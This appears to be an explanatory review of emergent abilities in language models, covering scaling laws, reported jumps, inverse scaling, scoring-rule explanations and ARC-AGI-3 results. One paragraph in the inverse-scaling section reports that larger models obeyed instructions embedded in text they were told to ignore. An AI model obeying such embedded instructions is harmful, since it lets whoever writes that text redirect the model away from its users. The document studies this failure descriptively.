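# Emergent abilities in language models: why they are hard to predict, how far they arise separately, and what parameter count can forecast

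## Scaling laws and what "emergent ability" means

A language model is a program that predicts text. An emergent ability is something that larger language models can do and smaller ones cannot, and that a forecast from the smaller models' scores would have missed. Adding three-digit numbers is one example. The term spread after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases. Emergent abilities matter because developers choose a model's size before they can test it, and an ability that nobody expected may be useful or dangerous. Researchers still disagree about how sudden these changes are, what causes them, and whether a better method could have predicted them.

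### Training, loss and scale

Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, a type of neural network. Before training, software cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This happens billions of times. The weights are the model's parameters. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

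Loss is the average error in these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, a measure called cross-entropy. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A lower loss is better, and researchers usually average it over text the model did not see in training.

Training compute, C, is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual estimate. To predict one token, a model with N parameters performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. Training a model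 with 12 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations.

"Scale" can mean parameter count, training tokens or training compute, and the choice can change which of two models counts as larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher has four times as many parameters, but the two models used roughly the same training compute.

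Training also involves chance. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly its starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the final performance of such runs differed widely. Developers often save copies of a model partway through training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to look for when an ability appeared. Some researchers also examine the model's internal parts, often its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it predicts the next one.

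### The power law for loss

As models grow, their loss falls along a curve regular enough to write down:

L(N) = L∞ + A·N^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model, because text is never fully predictable. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called this the irreducible loss and everything above it the reducible loss. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as N grows. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. This one assumes plenty of training text, and a fuller version also includes a term for D.

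Suppose α is 0.08. Increasing the parameter count tenfold then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.08), or about 0.83, which is a reduction of only about 17%. A hundredfold increase reduces it by about 31%. Halving the reducible loss would take a model nearly 6,000 times as large.

The best-known exponents near 0.08 come from fits with no floor. These fits set L∞ to zero, so the 17% reduction from ten times the parameters is a share of the whole loss. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076, which means that each doubling of N multiplied the loss by 0.95. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) reports 0.083 for six models from Pythia, a public family of research models, after leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the same Pythia results with a floor and found an exponent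 nearly twice as high, with a much better fit. At an exponent of 0.15, ten times the parameters would remove about 29% of the reducible loss, but the reducible loss is then only part of the total. Both fits use the same data points, so the higher exponent does not mean that the models improved faster. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a meaningful floor for language in 2020, which is one reason exponents from different papers are hard to compare.

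Researchers have nonetheless used scaling laws to make some impressive forecasts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But forecasts get worse the further they extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on models outside the range of the fit, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. It seems right to treat a scaling law as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does, as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

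A good forecast of loss predicts an average over millions of tokens, very few of which are the answers to sums. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* followed individual tokens across the Pythia models. Loss on most of them improved at several model sizes, but on some it dropped abruptly at one size, while the overall average kept falling smoothly. There was only one training run per size, so some of those drops could be noise. Even so, an average can fall smoothly while some of its parts drop suddenly, so a model could learn to add without a visible change in its loss curve.

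### From "More Is Different" to language models

The idea that growth in quantity can bring a change in kind is much older than language models. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that this would let anyone reconstruct the world from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

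One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia, a pyramid of four atoms, turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. The same laws apply throughout the series, and this new property appears gradually. Anderson also discussed phase transitions, where very large systems change state sharply, and noted that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the laws they needed. His essay therefore covers both gradual and abrupt changes, including some that were very hard to foresee.

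Wei and colleagues brought the idea to language models with a narrower definition. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." They added that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it, and that scores typically stay near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. They mostly measured scale as training compute. They warned that the threshold is not fixed, since a model trained on better data might acquire the ability at a smaller size. An explainer from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that the one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both.

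Some scientists who study complex systems think the word "emergence" is being misused. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that emergence requires a new and simpler description of a system, one that predicts its behavior without tracking every part. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water without following individual molecules. By this standard, emergence need not be abrupt, and a jump in test scores does not qualify without evidence that the network has reorganized internally. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, agree that an abrupt change in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as Anderson meant it. For McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, the defining feature is novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and nobody has established that novelty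 must be accompanied by unpredictability or discontinuity.

The objection to the word is fair, but it does little to solve the practical problem, because a developer whose next model can suddenly do something new has the same difficulty whatever term a physicist would use.

### Sharp, unpredictable, independent

Discussions of emergent abilities often conflate the claims that an ability appears sharply, that nobody could have predicted its appearance, and that different abilities appear independently. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, a family of models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters might be tested on addition and on unscrambling words.

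Suppose a model family's scores on tests of two abilities stay at zero up to 4 billion parameters and reach 90% at 8 billion. Suppose also that in several earlier families, both scores made the same jump whenever the loss fell below 2.2. The jump is sharp, but a researcher could have predicted the model size at which it would happen, because loss is easy to forecast. The two abilities also arose together.

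A change can be unpredictable without being sudden or differing between the two tests. Suppose both scores fall from 30% to 27% to 24% across the three smallest models, then rise to 28% and 32% in the next two. A line fitted to the first three scores would wrongly predict a further decline.

Two abilities can be independent even when both improve gradually and predictably. Suppose average scores on addition and unscrambling rise by five points with every doubling of model size, as they did in every earlier model family, so the next averages are easy to forecast. Suppose also that researchers train twenty models at each size with different seeds, and the models that are best at addition are only average at unscrambling. Once the researchers know a model's size, its addition score doesn't help them predict its unscrambling score.

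A sharp rise in ability is hard to predict by extending a trend, because the earlier scores are all near zero and show no trend to extend. A method that uses other information, such as the loss or a more sensitive test, may still work. Wei and colleagues claimed only that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, which is much weaker than claiming that they cannot be forecast at all. Krakauer and colleagues rightly ask what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean.

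If abilities arrive together, a developer can test for one to learn whether a model has the others. Otherwise, the developer has to look for each one, including those that nobody has thought to test.

The claims also need different evidence. To show that a rise is sharp, a researcher needs models at closely spaced sizes. A claim about prediction needs a forecast made before the result was known. A claim about independence is the hardest to support, because it requires measuring several abilities on the same models, preferably many models of one size.

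### The Pythia models

Until 2023 few outside researchers had models suited to such work, because companies usually released only the finished model, if they released anything. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a project led by the research group EleutherAI, introduced a family of models built for the purpose. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model saw the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order.

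The team released 154 checkpoints for each model. One is from before training began, ten are from the first 512 steps, and the rest are spaced 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. None of the earlier public families they surveyed offered more than 30. Researchers can load any checkpoint, test it, and examine its attention heads. The 70-million-parameter model has 48 heads, and the 12-billion-parameter model has 1,440. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, tracks the heads of a 14-million-parameter model, a later addition to the family, through all 154 checkpoints. Researchers still use Pythia to study scaling, as in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026).

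Every finished model in this design was trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises with parameter count, and comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of the two. The smallest of the original eight was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 25. Size is also ambiguous for small models, since the 70-million-parameter model has only 19 million parameters excluding the weights that represent its vocabulary.

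The original release also had only one run per size, which makes it hard to tell a lucky run from an effect of scale. Van der Wal and colleagues later trained nine new seeds at each of five sizes, adding 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Because of the cost, they trained only models of 410 million parameters or fewer, and none of these did better than guessing on the hardest tests. Pythia is therefore much better suited to studying how simple abilities form than to studying abilities that only far larger models have.

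With a well-fitted scaling curve and enough training text, researchers can use a model's parameter count to make a fair estimate of its loss before training. It is much less clear whether they can estimate its skill at addition or translation as accurately.

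## The jumps that have been reported

The best-known jump is in three-digit addition. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a family of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. None of the models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the largest got 80%.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used these scores to show that particular abilities can change suddenly while loss falls smoothly. A lower loss usually brings better results on average, but the score on any one task is harder to predict, just as one day's weather is harder to predict than a season's average.

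Other examples are less dramatic. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The improvement sped up, but the larger model still failed 87% of the time, so it is hard to call this a new ability.

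Ganguli and colleagues also described surprises that don't depend on a threshold. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, found they could get it to discuss any topic. A late discovery like this can look like emergence even if the model had the ability all along.

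### Thresholds in different model families

Wei and colleagues collected jumps from published results and recorded the model at which each one appeared. Most of their tests use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before a new question, and the model's weights don't change. The table gives some of their thresholds. OpenAI made GPT-3, DeepMind made Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google made LaMDA and PaLM.

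| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
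| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Unlike the other thresholds, the one for this technique is the model size at which writing out the steps began to work better than answering directly.

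Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing with one example in the prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or next-token training might be at fault, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance while still reading in one direction, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute, so the obstacle had been scale rather than design.

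The thresholds are imprecise because each is the size of the smallest tested model that passed. The change could have come anywhere between that size and the next one down. The results that Wei and colleagues used include no Gopher models between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and no Chinchilla models between 7 billion and 70 billion. The table puts the MMLU thresholds for Gopher and Chinchilla a factor of four apart, but both families could have started passing at 50 billion.

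The evidence for a difference in arithmetic is stronger. GPT-3's score jumped somewhere between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA still scored close to zero at nearly 30 billion. The gap remains when scale is measured as training compute. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA used almost exactly the same compute, about 2.3 × 10²² operations, but only GPT-3's score had jumped. GPT-3 was also trained on more than twice as many tokens, which may be part of the reason.

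### Linearity and breakthroughness

Whether a curve contains a jump is partly a matter of judgment. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers and published by Srivastava and colleagues in 2022, comes with two scores meant to settle it by calculation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. Put the models in order of size, and let d stand for the change in task score from one model to the next. Let I be the gap between the best and worst task scores, with a minus sign if the best model is smaller than the worst. Then:

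Linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

Suppose five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Every change is 20 points and I is 80, so linearity and breakthroughness are both 4. Now suppose the models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80. The final change of 77 points raises the mean of the squared changes, so linearity falls to about 2.1. The median of the squared changes is only 1, so breakthroughness rises to 80.

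Breakthroughness is very sensitive to small changes in the flat part of the curve. If the scores were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 80, breakthroughness would drop from 80 to 40, although the jump looks much the same. If the first four scores were all zero, the formula would divide by zero. Both formulas also use only the order of the models, not how far apart their sizes are. A family with no models between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters can therefore get a high breakthroughness score on a task where improvement would have looked gradual with more models.

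*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed models through training and compared their results on 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern. It plotted the results against perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose sharply once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. In models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the perplexities of right and wrong answers began to widen at the same point. These findings describe the six breakthrough tasks as a group, so accuracy on individual tasks may have jumped earlier or later.

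Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, without using the two formulas. They listed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. Another 40 fitted no category, often because the results were too noisy, and on the rest no model beat chance. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 had emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and the other 42 only with PaLM.

The categories with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, telling word senses apart, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, even though arithmetic supplied some of the first examples of emergence. Several simple arithmetic tasks are on the smooth list, while a modified arithmetic task is on the emergent one. Most categories had fewer than 20 tasks, and Wei and colleagues found no clear trend. The sorting is also inconsistent, since "periodic elements"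 is on the smooth list but is used elsewhere in the same paper as an example of emergence.

### Tasks that get worse, and sometimes recover

On some tasks, models do worse as their loss improves, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports a public contest to find examples. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3, and the organizers checked the results on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. The organizers awarded no higher prizes because no task showed serious real-world consequences convincingly enough.

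One winning task adds the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. For example, a model might have to choose whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models scored about as well as chance, but models in many families scored below chance once they were trained with more than roughly 10²² operations, apparently because they could connect beagles with dogs but missed the "not."

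McKenzie and colleagues explain this with a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. A small model can do neither. A larger model can do the easier task, which consistently leads it to the wrong answer. A still larger model may manage the real task, in which case its score would recover and the curve would be U-shaped.

Hindsight Neglect, another winner, has a similar trap. The prompt describes ten bets and labels each a good or bad decision. In all ten, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones happen to lose. The final question breaks this pattern. In one example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet was still bad because it loses $46.70 on average, so a model that judges by the outcome will get this wrong.

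All the models in the contest started near chance on Hindsight Neglect and fell below it at around 10²² operations. Accuracy dropped across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5. Then *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 100%. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further drop. It is unclear whether size caused the recovery, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, and McKenzie and colleagues did not know whether the tested version had received further training on human ratings or whether it should count as part of the same series.

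PaLM gives a better comparison, because its sizes are public. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance followed a U-shaped curve on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four. Even where performance recovered, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, as on a task that asks a model to copy a sentence without correcting its mistakes.

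These curves have only four points each. The smallest PaLM, with 1 billion parameters, was added to the original family and trained on 40 billion tokens, while the other three were trained on 780 billion. The first part of each curve therefore reflects a large increase in training text as well as in parameter count.

On some tasks, performance gets worse with scale. In one contest task, the prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Loss fell up to about 10²¹ operations, then rose, probably because larger models were better at following instructions and obeyed the ones they should have ignored. McKenzie and colleagues think this weakness is especially likely to persist with scale, although training that marks which text comes from the user could help.

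A badly balanced test can also produce a large change in accuracy. In another winning task, models judge whether a piece of logical reasoning is valid, and most model families went from nearly 100% accuracy to nearly 0% as they grew. The correct answer is always "Yes," so a model that merely came to prefer "No" for questions worded this way would show the same collapse.

### Single runs and chosen prompts

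Each point on these curves is a single training run, so luck could account for some of the jumps. Some researchers argue that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of them.

The prompt also affects how performance changes with size. Wei, Kim and colleagues added a single solved example to the prompts for the four tasks on which PaLM still got worse with size. With the same models, three of the curves became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also included written reasoning, accuracy on the logic test was close to 100% at every size. But on a test of rounding numbers, extra examples made the results worse for every model that McKenzie and colleagues tried them on. A threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a better prompt may reveal the ability in a smaller model.

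A list of jumps also can't show how common jumps are. The contest rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models did worse, and Wei and colleagues were looking for emergence when they searched the literature. Their sorting of BIG-bench is more informative because it covers the whole collection. They classified about a third of its tasks as emergent.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that no model beat chance on a task based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, now calls them ARC-AGI-1, and its *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the series, models went from almost total failure to high scores within months.

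ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, averages the results over the levels of each game and then over all the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the formula squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level.

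When the test launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to Alberto Romero's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The model's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, which gives every company's models the same basic interface.

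The human baseline may have changed. The Decoder described it in March as the second-best of ten players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it in September as the median among players who completed the level. Such a change could explain only a small part of the rise. If the median player needed twice as many actions as the second-best, the squared formula would at most quadruple a model's score, from 0.37% to about 1.5%.

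The rise was abrupt over time, but nobody can plot it against model size because OpenAI has not published these models' parameter counts. Successive releases can also differ in their training text and methods, so we cannot tell from the rise whether size was the cause.

Testing conditions also have a very large effect on scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. One preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarized old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra, which scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. With the same number of parameters, it reached 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%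 in November, but it now publishes results from both kinds of setup, so that score may not be comparable with the 62.7%.

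## How the scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

An addition test usually gives a model one point if every digit of its answer is right and nothing otherwise. A model that gets most digits right can therefore score zero, the same as a model that gets none right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules like this create many of the reported jumps. On their account, larger models get steadily better at predicting each token of an answer, but the score barely rises until that improvement is nearly complete.

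In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. An athlete's jumps get gradually higher with training, but the share of jumps that clear the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

### From one token to a whole answer

If a model's loss on a single token of the correct answer is ℓ, the model gave that token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that ℓ falls as a power law as parameter count grows, though their argument doesn't need that exact form. As ℓ falls toward zero, p rises smoothly toward 1.

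Now suppose the answer has L tokens, the model must get all of them right, and an error on one token makes an error on the next no more or less likely. The probabilities then multiply:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A gentler rule counts the mistakes. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the model only ever substitutes wrong tokens for right ones, its average is:

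edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

This falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give very different pictures:

| Probability of getting each token right (p) | Exact-match accuracy (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three mistakes from the average answer but adds only 11 points to accuracy. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake but adds more than 50 points. With a one-token answer, accuracy equals p, so the effect disappears.

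The size of the test matters too. Accuracy on a test of 100 questions can only change in steps of 1%, so the test cannot show an accuracy of 0.1%. A model with that accuracy would get every question wrong on about nine out of ten such tests, and a researcher would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test. Counting wrong tokens makes differences between models much easier to detect with the same 100 questions, because the answers contain 1,000 tokens, and 500 mistakes are easy to tell from 200. Schaeffer and colleagues add that jumps look sharper when researchers have tested only a few large models.

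The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is false. Suppose a model gets 90% of its ten-token answers entirely right and every token wrong in the rest. Then p is 0.9 and accuracy is also 0.9, but the formula gives 0.35. Errors can also lead to more errors, since each token a model generates depends on the earlier ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that the formula is imprecise when errors depend on one another, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through an answer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern on repetitive tasks. In all 19 combinations of model and task tested, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short outputs, then collapsed faster than p^L predicts. The formula explains why a curve can bend, but it doesn't reliably predict accuracy from p.

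### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the models improved steadily with size, so the difference came entirely from the scoring rule.

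When the tests included more questions, every model did better than chance, including the smallest. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The small models could do a little arithmetic, but earlier tests had too few questions to show it.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule exaggerated the jump, but weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth. None of the four models falls between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap that contains GPT-3's entire jump in three-digit addition. The four points could look like a smooth curve even if the improvement between them was abrupt.

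The same effect appears in much newer models when the task gets longer. One task in *StepBench* (2026) is to put a procedure's shuffled steps back in order. GPT-5.6 Sol got the exact order right 86.8% of the time with two steps but only 33.1% with nine or more. A score based on edit distance fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6, because the model's order was usually close to the correct one. Requiring the exact order also marks some workable answers wrong, since some steps can be swapped without harm.

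Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 survey, replied to the argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argued that people often need an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance is a strange measure of closeness for numbers because, if each digit is a token, 377 and 978 are both one mistake away from 378.

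Wei's reply is about which score matters, while the argument he was answering is about why that score jumps, so both can be right. A small gain in accuracy per step can make a large practical difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula around to ask how many steps, H, a model can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 90% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy, the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. The last gain is less than one percentage point, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, and the paper's experiments found that accuracy changes over a long task. Even so, a user who needs 500 correct steps in a row would see a real change in what the model can do.

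### BIG-bench and vision models

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metrics produced jumps across BIG-bench. They reasoned that jumps caused by changes in the models should appear under every reasonable metric. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. More than 92% of the jumps in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent tasks appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Exact string match requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other.

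The 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues compare it with the number of metrics when they should compare it with how often BIG-bench uses each one. If nine-tenths of all BIG-bench scores came from these two metrics, nine-tenths of the jumps would too, even if the choice of metric had no effect. Their warning about chance is more persuasive. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations, and a few are likely to look like jumps by chance.

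Stronger evidence came from rescoring LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. On some tasks its performance jumped under multiple-choice grade, but those jumps disappeared under the Brier score. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.40 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60 across four models, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1 between the second and third models, while the Brier score falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16.

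Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, they found that loss on the correct answers was falling even among small models that scored near chance. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because scores on three tasks that required written answers jumped under every available metric, including ones that give partial credit.

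A metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, but it normally gives zero if no run of four words matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a slight increase in errors per token made BLEU fall sharply. The bends that Wei and colleagues saw in the loss itself, at the same model sizes where the scores jumped, are harder to attribute to the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that some jumps on MMLU remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all.

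In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt change. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a photograph and then rebuild it. The error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew, but scoring the networks by the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff produced a jump at some cutoffs. They also tested transformers that label handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images rose steadily, but a jump appeared when a model had to label several images in a row correctly to earn a point.

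These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump without any sudden change in the model, but they can't show that this happened in GPT-3 or PaLM.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, so p^L doesn't explain why these scores are erratic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the cause in the way testing software calculates them. The calculation has four steps:

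1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm back into an ordinary probability.
3. Ignore everything except the listed options, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Mark the question correct if the right option now has the highest probability.

The team tested five model families, including Pythia, on twelve question sets. For each question, they measured the correlation between training compute and the result of each step, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step did not change the ranking of the models. The third step reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the fourth reduced it further. Most of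 the other question sets and model families showed the same pattern.

The damage begins at the third step because that is where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose three models of increasing size answer a question with four options:

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options combined | Right option after rescaling | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Correct |
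| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Correct |

The probability of the right option rises with each increase in model size, yet the answer is marked correct, then wrong, then correct again. Even a perfect forecast of that probability could fail to predict these changes in the mark.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute increases. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Wei and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their averages on three BIG-bench tasks. The log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller models, then separated at about the size where accuracy rose.

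Using more questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the mark changes only if one of them is strong enough to compete with the right option, so these shifts don't cancel out the way random measurement errors do.

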